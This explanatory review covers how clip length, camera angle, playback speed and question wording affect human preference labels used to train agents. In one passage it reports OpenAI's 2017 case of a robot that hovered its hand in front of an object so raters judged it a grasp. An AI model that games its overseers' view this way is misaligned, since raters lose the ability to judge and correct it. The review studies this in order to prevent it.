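When the result of a decision depends on chance, a clip shows only one of the possible outcomes. Suppose a gamble either wins 11 or loses 10, with equal probability, and declining it gives 0. Raters who always prefer the larger sum will rank winning above declining and declining above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, although the gamble is worth taking only when the prize exceeds 10. For tasks involving chance, Knox and colleagues define regret by the expected result of each decision, so buying a lottery ticket still counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface can influence which they judge.

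### How people judged three-move clips

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards in dollars. Besides coins and the goal, the map had roadblocks, more expensive brick roads, and sheep that ended the game with a $50 loss. After practice rounds, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The team discarded answers from people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

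Regret predicted these answers better than partial return did. Cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the answers people actually gave, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to giving the typical answer a probability of 50%, 54% and 56%. Neither model predicts individual answers well, but partial return improved on guessing by little more than half as much as regret did. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

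A more flexible formula, with a separate weight on each part of regret, reached a loss of 0.55. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the prospects at the end of the clip had a weight of 0.94 and those at the start −0.53, compared with 1 and −1 under pure regret. People therefore gave nearly full weight to where a clip left the van, but only about half the weight to where it began.

That matters because the software, not the agent, decides where a clip begins. If two clips show perfect driving, one starting 4 moves from the goal and the other 14, both have a regret of 0. Under the fitted weights, people would still choose the clip that starts nearer the goal about 80% of the time.

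The team also split the human answers into sets of different sizes and trained reward functions on each set. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but the regret model did so more often with 18 to 91 answers.

These workers knew the map, the prices and the location of the goal, so they could estimate what would happen after the third move. The contractors in the 2017 study had only a sentence or two of instructions and a video clip. They may have had less basis for estimating what would happen next, and their answers may have been closer to comparisons of partial return.

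### Lengths from 1 to 20 steps, with simulated raters

Knox and colleagues varied clip length only in simulation. They generated 30 delivery maps and clips of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 random moves. A program labelled pairs of clips by either partial return or regret, and they learned the reward using the same model that had produced the labels.

When labels followed partial return without noise, longer clips clearly helped. The rank correlation between clip length and the share of maps with near-optimal results averaged 0.80 across seven dataset sizes. With noisy labels, the correlation was 0.51 and the benefit was smaller. When labels followed regret, clip length made no significant difference without noise and only a minor one with noise. With noiseless labels and clips of 20 moves, the partial return and regret models performed about equally well.

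This pattern makes sense because regret already counts what happens after a clip, so a longer clip adds less, while partial return counts a consequence only if it falls within the clip. But no fixed length is enough for every task. For any chosen length, Knox's team show how to construct a task in which noiseless partial-return labels fit two reward functions that require opposite actions.

The simulation held the number of comparisons fixed, so 20-move clips gave raters 20 times as many moves to judge as single-move clips. Its result is therefore consistent with the 2017 finding that longer clips help more per clip, but it does not test how much they help per frame. The simulation also does not model raters losing track of what happens in a long clip.

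In a separate test, the team deliberately trained on labels that followed one preference model with an algorithm that assumed the other. Both mismatches made learning worse than a matching pair did, but assuming partial return when the labels followed regret did less damage than assuming regret when the labels followed partial return. If people think ahead, the common assumption of partial return is the less harmful of the two errors.

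### Foresight against sample size

A longer clip leaves less for the rater to guess, but raters can then watch fewer clips in the same time. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) expresses this trade-off as a formula. Its method trains a policy directly from comparisons of clips, without a reward model. It assumes that raters add up the rewards in a clip, plus an estimate of what the agent will earn afterwards if it keeps behaving the same way. This is easier than judging clips by regret, which requires raters to know the best possible play. In the delivery game, a rater only has to notice that the van in clip A is driving away from the goal.

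Suppose that the rater's estimate of the future can be wrong by up to ν. Let L be the clip length, N the total number of steps that raters watch, and γ the discount factor, a number just below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the policy is then no more than

√(L × ln(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) × ν.

The first term grows with L because the same viewing budget covers fewer clips. The second shrinks with L because the rater is guessing about a more distant future, which is discounted more heavily. The table shows the limit for γ = 0.99, ν = 20 and δ = 0.05, in a task where the highest possible value is 100.

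| Clip length in steps | 10,000 steps watched | 100,000 steps watched | 1,000,000 steps watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 25.8 | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| 400 | 38.8 | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 60.7 | 19.2 | 6.1 |

Of these five clip lengths, 1 step works best with the smallest label budget, 200 steps with the middle one, and 400 with the largest. Short clips work better when labels are scarce because most of the error is then sampling error. More labels reduce sampling error but cannot remove errors of foresight, so longer clips work better with a larger budget.

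Assmus and colleagues found the same tendency in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, averaging 4,000 runs for each setting, and the best length rose with the budget. But their rater was a program that used the rewards the agent actually collected after the clip, so its forecasts were wrong only because of chance variation in each run. The formula also assumes that ν is the same at every clip length and that the rater adds up the visible rewards correctly even in long clips. If the rater's attention slips in long clips, the best length will be shorter than the formula gives.

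They ran a related test while training a language model to produce less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while two rival methods compared whole passages. As passages grew from 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments), SP3O needed fewer training steps to reduce toxicity, while the other two needed more. Comparing short excerpts lost little information here, because an automatic classifier supplied the labels and toxicity is usually visible within a sentence.

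Another drawback of long clips, which the formula omits, is that the reward model has to divide the credit for each answer among more steps. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, measured the effect on ten simulated robot-arm tasks by comparing two ways of training a policy on the same learned scores. One used the score of each step, as standard RLHF does, and the other gave every step the score of its whole clip.

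With step scores, performance fell sharply once clips were longer than one step, and most of the drop had occurred by about 16 steps. With clip scores, performance was much more stable. The team kept the total number of steps about equal, so shorter clips came with more comparisons. In their main test, with 500 preferences over 64-step clips, the success rate was 78% with clip scores and 63% or 67% with step scores, depending on the type of network.

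A program produced these labels too, so the fall reflects the difficulty of dividing credit among the steps in a clip, not a change in judgement. The clips came from four policies of different skill, so the steps within a clip tended to be equally good or bad. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that scoring whole clips would work less well if clips mixed good and bad actions. They also don't recommend asking human raters to judge single steps, because the raters would have too little context.

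### The case for whole trajectories

One way to avoid the problems caused by cutting trajectories into clips is to compare whole trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) do this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which tests a method that uses preferences to correct a faulty reward function. They argue that labels based on sums of reward over short clips do not match human judgement, as the delivery experiment showed. Labels based on regret would be better, but computing regret takes a great deal of computation in their tasks, which include insulin dosing and motorway traffic. When two trajectories start in the same state and end in the same state, and chance plays no part, the difference in their sums equals the difference in their regrets, so using whole trajectories avoids having to choose between sums and regret.

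In the delivery game, for example, if both clips run to the end, A makes ten moves and takes two coins, B makes four moves, and both reach the goal. B's total reward is 4 points higher, which equals the difference in regret. An algorithm that assumes raters compare total reward can then fit their answers with the true values of −1 for a move and 1 for a coin.

Comparing whole trajectories makes credit harder to assign, because it must be divided over the entire task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this difficulty caused the noise in their results. Their trajectories run from 100 to 5,760 steps, and a program labelled them all. Few people would watch two trajectories of thousands of steps each before answering, although an AI judge could read the record. The argument is a good one for researchers who want to simulate raters realistically, but it does not establish that people can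 compare long trajectories accurately.

### Peaks, endings and duration

Longer clips should make small differences easier to see. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare videos of simulated robots and found that their answers matched the true reward less often as the two clips' returns got closer. If one gait earns 0.1 more per step than another, it is ahead by 1.5 after 15 steps and by 6 after 60. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that raters will choose it 82% of the time in the shorter clips and 99.8% in the longer ones. Mu and colleagues did not vary clip length, so they did not test whether people improve that much. The prediction also assumes that raters add up the reward from each moment, and psychologists have found that people do not judge long episodes that way.

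In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people pleasant and unpleasant films of different lengths. The viewers reported their feelings moment by moment and then rated each film as a whole. Length had little effect on the overall ratings (duration neglect), which depended mainly on a few moments, particularly the most intense and the last (the peak-end rule). In a second experiment, 96 people ranked the films, and length mattered even less to those who ranked them from memory.

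In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, published the same year, Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men hold a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial added discomfort to that of the shorter one, but 22 of the 32 men chose to repeat the longer one. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the same pattern among 154 patients having a colonoscopy. The worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes predicted how patients remembered the procedure, but its length did not. In a 2003 randomised trial of 682 patients, doctors prolonged half of the procedures by leaving the instrument in place for a short, less painful period at the end. Those patients rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale.

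Balca Alaybek and colleagues (2022) combined the later research in a set of meta-analyses, *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* The average of peak and end correlated at about 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, while duration correlated at about 0.03. However, the plain average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well as peak and end did. In a series of experiments, Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis (2016) found that people gave endings no special weight. Duration neglect is therefore better established than the special role of peaks and endings.

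A model that adds up the rewards for each step can learn the wrong reward if raters judge clips by average quality and the clips differ in length. Suppose a rater sees 20 steps and 60 steps of equally good walking and calls it a tie. The two sums can be equal only if a step of good walking is worth 0. When all clips have the same length, averaging is harmless because the average is the sum divided by a constant. Whole trajectories often differ in length, so they are more exposed to this problem than clips of a fixed size.

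A rater who judges clips by their peaks causes errors in the learned reward even when all clips are the same length. For example, a stumble might make a clip 3 points worse in the rater's judgment whether it lasts 10 steps or 30. The reward model has to penalize stumbling by the step. If it is fitted to equal numbers of comparisons between each kind of stumble and a clip without one, the penalty comes out at about 0.16 per step, or 1.6 for the short stumble and 4.8 for the long one. The trained policy will do too little to avoid brief, serious faults and too much to avoid prolonged ones.

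Endings could bias the learned reward less when raters see short clips than when they see whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues note that their formula treats raters as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. If raters do favour good endings but the software cuts clips at arbitrary points, the same event will come last in some clips and early in others, so much of the bias should average out. Whole trajectories always end with the final stage of the task, so the learned reward would consistently give that stage extra weight.

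One remedy is to have the model learn how much each moment counts. Preference Transformer, which Changyeon Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the plain sum with a weighted one and computes the weights from the whole clip. In a small test by Taranovic and colleagues with ten human labellers, it reached 77% success at opening a door, against 64% for a method that uses plain sums. The two were nearly level at pressing a button (55% and 53%). The methods differ in other ways too, so the test does not isolate the effect of the weights.

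The psychological results may not apply to raters and need to be checked. Most of those participants judged their own pleasure or pain over a minute or more, whereas raters judge a machine's performance over a few seconds, with a second clip beside it. Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein (2000) found that people pay more attention to duration when answering depends less on a standard of comparison they have to supply themselves. Showing two clips together may also make raters pay more attention to duration.

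### Length and human raters

No published experiment appears to have varied clip length with human raters and then measured the resulting reward or policy. The 2017 paper came closest, reporting without giving figures that people's comparisons of longer clips were more helpful. The later tests of clip length all used programs as raters.

Knox and colleagues report a related result from human answers about where clips stop. In the first stage of their data collection, the two clips in a pair contained the same number of moves before any ending. With such pairs, an algorithm that assumes raters compare summed rewards cannot determine whether each move has a reward of -1 or +1. If the learned reward for moves is positive, the best plan is to drive around forever and never deliver.

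They therefore collected more answers, including some on pairs in which one clip reached the end of the game sooner than the other, and set the reward after the end to 0. With these pairs, the algorithm learned near-optimal driving. Removing them, without changing people's answers to the remaining pairs, lowered its score to −12.7, on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is what random moves achieve. The regret model scored 0.999 without these pairs.

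## Do camera angle and playback speed change judgements?

Raters see only as much of a task as the clip length allows, and camera angle and playback speed determine how that part looks. In one well-known case, a robot learned the wrong behaviour because raters saw it from a single camera.

### A hand in front of the object

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects, with raters judging it from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object instead of grasping it. This looked like grasping to the raters.

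A camera flattens three dimensions into two, so it loses information about depth. Let z be a point's distance straight ahead of the lens, and let x and y be its sideways and upward distances. The point appears in the picture at (fx/z, fy/z), where f depends only on the lens. Scaling x, y and z by the same positive factor leaves this position unchanged, so all points on one line of sight appear at the same spot. A hand that holds an object and a hand that hovers in front of it can therefore look almost the same.

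When a hand stops directly between the camera and an object, the main visible difference from a hand that has reached the object is its size. If the object is 100 cm from the camera and the hand stops 10 cm short, the hand looks 11% wider than it would at the object. Few raters would notice that in a short clip. Shadows and surface texture help people judge depth in real scenes, but simple simulations often show little of either.

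In the terms of Lang and colleagues, the real grasp and the false one produce nearly the same display, so raters could only give them nearly the same value. The agent probably came across the false grasp first, because hovering in the right place is easier than closing a hand around an object. Labels on new clips from the same camera would only have repeated the error.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. Lines in fixed places can serve as landmarks. For example, if the hand covers a line in front of the object, the hand must be nearer the camera than the line and cannot be touching the object. A second camera at the side would show the 10 cm gap directly.

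The post shows the behaviour in one animation and gives no figures for how often it occurred or how well the lines worked. It is still good evidence that the camera view can change what an agent learns, because putting a hand exactly there makes sense only from the raters' camera position.

### The same robot paths in three views

De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) used human raters and a more ordinary task to study how a change of view affects both the raters' answers and the policy trained on them. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, a simulated wheeled robot drives to a goal past some boxes and a person standing still. The team trained four policies to behave differently from one another and used them to generate 500 pairs of paths. Both paths in a pair had the same start and goal, and the team discarded any in which the robot hit something or crossed its own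 track.

Each of 31 participants judged 25 of these pairs in three views:

- Virtual reality (VR): the participant wore a headset and stood where the simulated person stood.
- First-person video: a camera in the same place turned to follow the robot. This was the bystander's view, not the robot's.
- Video from above: the picture showed the whole path, with a wooden mannequin in place of the person.

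This produced 2,325 labels. The two paths in a pair played one after the other, and participants had to choose one. They saw each pair once in each view, with the views in random order.

| Views compared | Same answer in both views | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| VR and video from above | 69.2% | 9.6 points |
| VR and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points |
| Video from above and first-person video | 67.0% | 14.2 points |

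People changed about 8 answers in 25 between views. Two sets of random answers would differ half the time, so people kept some of their preferences. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the interface and that researchers should use the same interface throughout.

The agreement rates alone do not show that the view caused the changes. Ordinary inconsistency could produce all three figures, and measuring it would have required participants to judge the same pair twice in the same view, which nobody did. For example, if a participant picks the path they usually prefer 81% of the time, whatever the view, two answers about the same pair will match in 0.81² + 0.19² = 69% of cases.

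With 25 pairs each, people's agreement rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 9 points, even if everyone had the same underlying rate. The standard deviation for VR and the video from above was close to that, at 9.6 points. For the two kinds of video it was 14.2 points, well above the level expected by chance, so people probably differed in how consistently they answered across those views.

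The direction of the changes is better evidence for an effect of the view, since random inconsistency should change answers equally in both directions. When participants answered differently in VR and on video, the path they chose on video tended to be shorter and straighter, and sometimes took the robot closer to the person. They also favoured straighter paths in the video from above than in the first-person video. This pattern is plausible because a detour is obvious from above, while someone who seems to be standing in the robot's way may care more about how close it comes. But de Heuvel and colleagues did not test these differences statistically, because they had not controlled how the two paths in each pair differed.

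They then fitted a separate reward model to the 775 labels from each view and trained a policy on each model. The learned reward made up 20% of the total reward, and the other 80% was an ordinary task reward for reaching the goal quickly and smoothly without collisions. A fourth policy, the baseline, used only the task reward. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs per policy.

| | VR | Video from above | First-person video | Baseline |
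|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Area under the path (smaller is straighter) | 2.2 m² | 1.8 m² | 3.4 m² | 2.1 m² |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Collisions | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

The policy trained on VR labels stayed 13 cm further from the person than the policy trained on overhead-view labels, which drove the straightest routes. Both differences match how raters' answers changed with the view. The overhead-view policy also came 5 cm closer to the person than the baseline did.

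The first-person policy fits less well, because it took the longest paths of all even though participants favoured shorter paths on video than in VR. One possible cause, which has little to do with the view, is a constant offset in the learned reward. Adding 0.5 to the learned score of every step would not change any comparison between clips of equal length, but with a weight of 20% it would add 0.1 to the robot's reward for each additional step. The first-person policy took about 56 steps per run and the others about 50. De Heuvel and colleagues did not examine this explanation.

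The differences between views could also be due to chance. The paper reports only one policy per view, so the 1,000 runs show how that policy behaves but can't show how much the results would change if training were repeated. Even within those runs, the differences in collision rates are small enough to be chance. The study makes it likely that the view affected the trained robot, but three policies are too few to show how large the effect is.

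Participants strongly preferred VR. They felt more confident in their judgements than with either kind of video and had more fun, and 81% ranked VR as the most useful view. Since the task had no correct answers, greater confidence does not mean that the VR labels were better.

### Views that make a task easier to follow

Other research measures whether people can see what they need to. In *Best Viewpoints for External Robots or Sensors Assisting Other Robots* (2020), Dufek, Xiao and Murphy asked 31 expert operators of bomb-disposal robots to steer a simulated robot using the view from an external camera. The operators had to touch a block without hitting its neighbours, pass through a narrow opening, drop a cylinder into a bin and cross a ridge. The camera was at one of 30 positions on a dome around the task, 1.5 m from its centre.

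The team grouped neighbouring positions that gave similar results. Compared with the worst group for each task, the best group reduced completion time by 14 to 59% and errors by 87 to 100%. The best positions differed between tasks but not between the two models of robot.

These figures measure how well operators control a robot, not how well raters judge one, and an operator who misjudges a distance causes a collision rather than just giving a wrong answer. Both operators and raters have to see whether the gripper clears the next block, though, so a camera position that hides this from operators probably hides it from raters too. A fixed camera may also show one stage of a trajectory well and the next badly, which would make labels for the badly shown stages less reliable.

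Letting people choose their own view might not help, since Dufek and colleagues cite earlier work in which people chose poor ones. *VISTA* (2026), by Jia, Li and colleagues, presents software that chooses the view automatically. At each step of a task, it moves the camera to show the part that matters, such as a handle or a lid, while keeping enough of its surroundings in the picture. In a test with 21 people, its views ranked first in 96% of tasks, ahead of those from a fixed camera and an older automatic method. The views also raised the success rate of AI agents operating simulated appliances by a factor of up to 2.1.

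Neither result shows that people would rate behaviour more accurately from these views. If software keeps the camera on the handle, raters might also not see the robot knock over a cup behind it.

### Who is visible on screen

Psychologists have studied camera angle more thoroughly in videos of people, largely because police and courts use such videos as evidence. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared police video from body cameras, which sit on an officer's chest and show little of the officer, with video from dashboard cameras, which film the officer from outside. Viewers rated how intentional an action was on a scale from 1 to 7.

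| What viewers saw | Viewers | Body camera | Outside camera | Body camera with arms or feet visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police shootings and a broken car window | 250 | 5.10 | 5.61 | |
| One man bumping into another | 105 | 2.66 | 3.25 | |
| One woman bumping into another | 220 | 2.79 | 3.58 | |
| Everyday acts, such as tipping over a cup | 308 | 4.97 | 6.40 | 6.46 |
| The same everyday acts, new viewers | 425 | 5.42 | 6.61 | 6.58 |

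In the bumping scenes, both cameras filmed the same moment, so the behaviour was identical. Across all eight experiments, the pooled effect was a correlation of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.38). If ratings follow a bell curve, with an effect this size a randomly chosen viewer of the outside view gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the body-camera view about two times in three.

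In the everyday acts, the actors tipped over the cup on purpose, so the low ratings from the ordinary body-camera view were the less accurate ones. The gap disappeared when the actor's arms or feet were visible. Adding a photograph and the name of the person wearing the camera barely helped, with an average rating of 5.48 against 5.42 without them. Viewers apparently needed to see the body move. However, the visible-limb comparison is imperfect because the camera was on the actor's shoulder when the limbs were visible and on the chest when they were not.

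Turner and colleagues also tested whether viewers of body-camera footage were siding with the officer whose view they shared. Instructing people to take the officer's perspective did not change the gap between the cameras, and neither did telling them that an innocent person had been hurt. Across the study's 26 videos, the share of time the actor was on screen predicted the intent ratings. Once the analysis included that share, the type of camera made no significant difference.

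In the last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury service read a police report, and some also watched a video of the incident. Those who watched body-camera footage again rated intent lower than those who watched dashboard-camera footage (3.09 against 3.63), and fewer of them would have charged the officer with assault (49% against 71%). But people who read only the report rated intent lowest, at 2.10, and 73% of them would have charged the officer. Presentation can therefore shift two related judgements in opposite directions, so predicting one from the other is risky.

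In research on filmed confessions, what the camera showed had a similar influence on judgements. In Lassiter and Irvine's *Videotaped Confessions* (1986), 24 students watched a mock interrogation. They judged the confession least coerced when the camera showed the suspect, more coerced when it showed both people equally, and most coerced when it showed the detective.

Lassiter, Geers and colleagues (2002) tested whether camera focus affects verdicts in *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions*. They re-created a real manslaughter trial on video, with a 30-minute confession and two and a half hours of other material, and showed it to 205 mock jurors. When the camera had focused on the suspect, 31% voted guilty, compared with 15% when it had shown the suspect and detective equally. Some jurors heard the judge warn them not to let the camera's perspective influence them, but neither this warning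 nor a more general one reliably reduced the difference. The groups contained only 14 to 32 people each, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings.

In a second study, 42 adults discussed the case before voting. Focusing the camera on the detective instead of showing both men equally cut the conviction rate by 35 percentage points. Many experts consider this confession false, but nobody has proved that it was. Lassiter and colleagues also describe a later experiment based on the case of Peter Reilly, who was cleared after his conviction. Viewers were again least likely to think the suspect guilty when the camera showed the interrogator, so that view led to more accurate judgements. The advantage may not extend to true or voluntary confessions.

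Professional experience does not seem to prevent this effect. Grits for Breakfast (2007), a criminal justice blog, reports an experiment by Lassiter in which judges and law-enforcement officers also considered a confession more voluntary when the camera showed only the suspect.

The confession studies suggest a risk for robots that work with people, because viewers tend to attribute events to whoever is most prominent in the picture. If a person and a robot fumble a cup during a handover while the camera follows the robot, raters may blame the robot for the person's mistake, and the reward model will then penalise the robot's correct behaviour.

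### Slow motion and intent

Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) tested the effect of playback speed in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*. In four experiments, 1,610 people watched either surveillance footage of a fatal shooting or a replay of violent contact in American football. Those who saw the action in slow motion were more likely to judge it intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act.

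The team also combined individual answers into simulated juries. The odds of a unanimous verdict of first-degree murder were about four times as high for juries that had seen only slow motion. Requiring unanimity magnifies small differences between individual jurors. In a jury of 12, raising each juror's chance of voting for murder from 85% to 93% multiplies the odds of a unanimous murder verdict by about four.

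In four further experiments with 2,737 people, Caruso and colleagues found that showing the footage at both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it. Telling viewers the playback speed may do even less. In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) showed people four basketball fouls at normal, half and quarter speed. Viewers who saw the playback speed on screen gave lower intent ratings overall, but their ratings still rose as the video slowed down.

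A study of football referees used experts and many more clips. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) asked 88 elite referees from five countries to judge 60 tackles from international matches. Each referee saw half of the tackles at normal speed and half at quarter speed. Both versions showed the same action, which lasted about 3 seconds at normal speed and 12 at quarter speed.

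Slow motion led to harsher punishments, multiplying the odds of a more severe decision by about 2.5. But the share of decisions that matched those of an expert panel hardly changed, at 63% in slow motion and 61% at normal speed. The numbers in the paper's statistical model explain how both can be true. For a typical tackle that the panel considered worth a yellow card, they imply the following decisions:

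| Decision | Normal speed | Slow motion |
|---|---|---|
| No card | 13% | 6% |
| Yellow card | 81% | 81% |
| Red card | 6% | 13% |

Raters make as many mistakes in slow motion as at normal speed, but harsh mistakes replace lenient ones. A check that measures only accuracy would miss this bias.

Mather and Breivik (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* They tested 80 of the 100 officials who handle matches in England's top two divisions. The officials judged 60 incidents from foreign leagues, of which the on-field referees had treated 20 as ordinary fouls, 20 as yellow-card offences and 20 as red-card offences. Before judging each incident, the officials watched it twice in slow motion, twice at normal speed or once at each speed.

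Officials who saw only slow motion called 53.8% of incidents deliberate, compared with 56.3% for those who saw only normal speed. The difference is not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points lower to 2 points higher with slow motion, so slow motion is unlikely to cause a large average increase in perceived intent for these officials and incidents.

In slow motion, yellow-card incidents looked less deliberate and less serious, while red-card incidents looked more serious. Mather and Breivik suggest that slow motion helps officials tell moderate offences from severe ones. But officials' decisions matched those of a panel of senior referees about as often in slow motion (55.4%) as at normal speed (55.0%).

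Half of the officials saw a wide view and half a close view from a different position. The angle had no significant effect on judgements of contact, intent or punishment. In *That was a foul!*, Vater, Schnyder and Müller (2024) ran a smaller experiment in which ten amateur referees judged animated re-creations of 18 football incidents, each from three angles and three distances. Neither angle nor distance changed their overall accuracy, though they felt less certain from further away. With only ten referees, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

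### Why the football studies disagree

Expertise cannot explain the difference between the two main football studies, because both tested elite officials. It may still matter when comparing those studies with Caruso's experiments, which used members of the public. The contractors who rated robots and Atari games in 2017 were closer in expertise to the public than to elite officials.

A more likely reason is how the videos were cut. Spitz and colleagues showed the same action at both speeds, so the slow version lasted four times as long. Mather and Breivik kept every clip at 6 seconds, so the slow version showed 1.5 seconds of play, while the normal version showed 6 seconds, including more of what happened before and after the contact. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of speed with that of context. Robot videos involve the same choice, since a 1.5-second clip shows 1.5 seconds of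 behaviour at normal speed but less than 0.4 seconds at quarter speed.

The officials in Mather and Breivik's study also saw every incident twice, while the referees in Spitz and colleagues' study saw each tackle once. A second viewing at normal speed might let people pick up details that slow motion shows on the first viewing.

The number of clips also matters. Mather and Breivik criticise Caruso's sports experiment for using a single tackle. Testing hundreds of viewers can show how slow motion changes judgements of that tackle, but not whether it has the same effect on judgements of other tackles. If slow motion makes some incidents look worse and others look better, as in Mather and Breivik's results, an experiment with one clip can find either effect depending on the clip.

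In four more recent experiments, ordinary viewers attributed more intent as videos slowed down (Schütz, Betsch and Plessner, *The impact of video speed on intention attribution*, 2026). Each experiment had between 81 and 104 participants. Three used animated stick figures committing fouls or assaults, and the fourth used real sports videos. The effect therefore does not depend on one particular recording, although it remains unclear how often it affects trained officials.

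### When a biased view changes the reward

Most of these experiments asked people to rate one video at a time. Raters who compare two clips may be less vulnerable, because a bias that affects both clips equally cancels out. If a view adds b to the apparent value of every clip, the Bradley–Terry formula uses

(R(A) + b) − (R(B) + b) = R(A) − R(B),

and the labels are the same as they would be without the bias. A view changes the learned reward only if it affects some behaviours more than others, or if raters see the two clips in different views.

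When raters compare clips, the football study that found no average bias matters more than the one that found a bias. Spitz and colleagues found that slow motion made decisions harsher by about the same amount for all three kinds of tackle, so most of that bias would cancel if raters compared two tackles in slow motion. Mather and Breivik found no average bias, but slow motion widened the gap between moderate and severe offences, and that effect would remain in a comparison. If normal speed made two faults look 1 point apart and slow motion made them look 1.4 points apart, the reward model would learn the larger difference. The policy would then commit more of the moderate fault to avoid the severe one.

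The body-camera effect might also cancel out when both robots in a comparison are filmed the same way, since Turner and colleagues found no reliable difference among the four everyday acts in how much the camera changed the ratings. But if one robot is filmed from outside and the other by a camera on its own body, the bias would affect only one side. Labels that combine several views carry this risk, which supports de Heuvel and colleagues' advice to keep the interface the same. Using one view throughout does not correct a preference that the view itself creates, such as raters preferring straight paths when they watch from above.

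It is also uncertain how far judgements of intent or blame apply to a robot. Raters normally say which behaviour is better, not whether the robot intended it. In the jury experiment, intent was only weakly related to whether people would charge the officer, so changing perceived intent might have little effect on an overall preference.

How much time a robot seems to have to act could matter more, at least to raters who judge its decisions and not just the outcome. If a stumble plays in slow motion, they may think the robot had plenty of time to recover and rate it lower than they would at normal speed. The rating of a robot walking steadily beside it would not drop. None of the experiments on playback speed tested this with robots or fitted a reward model to the answers.

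Findings about depth perception apply most directly to robots, because they do not depend on whether the rater thinks the robot has intentions. Errors in depth perception also do not cancel out, because they affect some behaviours more than others. In OpenAI's grasping task, the camera angle made a hand hovering in front of the object look better than it was, but did not make a real grasp look any better.

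## Do question wording, order and comparison format change preferences?

Two people can watch the same clips from the same angle at the same speed and still judge different things. When asked "Which is better?", one may compare what happened in the clips and the other how sensible the driving was. Designers can easily change the wording of the question, the order of the items, and whether raters score clips or compare them. Any of these choices could bias the labels or help correct them.

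### Steering raters when the true reward is known

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, reused the delivery game from the clip-length experiments. Participants learned what every move, coin and obstacle was worth before they compared any clips, so the researchers knew the true reward. The researchers then tried to get participants to judge clips by partial return (the sum of the rewards in a clip) or by regret (how far its decisions fall short of the best available). A learning algorithm has to assume that raters use some measure like these, and it should recover the reward better if they actually use the one it assumes.

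In one intervention, 39 people saw each clip's partial return beside it, 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and 42 controls saw only the clips. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers. This could not work as a remedy in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward that RLHF is supposed to learn, but it shows how much an interface can influence people's preferences.

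Another intervention had each group of 10 people practise calculating one of the measures and labelling pairs of clips by it, with feedback. It also taught them how not to choose, for example by telling the partial-return group to ignore how well the van might do later. The final question named the measure ("which path has the highest score so far?"), so the effect of training includes an effect of wording.

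The cheapest intervention changed only the question, with nine people in each group:

- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's answers matched the target measure. It also shows how often the rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving, meaning at least 90% of the possible improvement over random moves.

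| What changed | Target measure | Match, control group | Match, steered group | Learned reward against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better, but level with the most data |
| Number shown | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
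| Question only | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Showing or teaching a measure raised the match to about 75% in all four cases, and each increase was statistically significant. The question about immediate outcomes had a smaller but significant effect, equivalent to about 5 of each person's roughly 48 answers. The question about decision-making had no detectable effect on the labels. Answers to the neutral question already matched regret about 70% of the time, so the new wording may have described what people were doing anyway.

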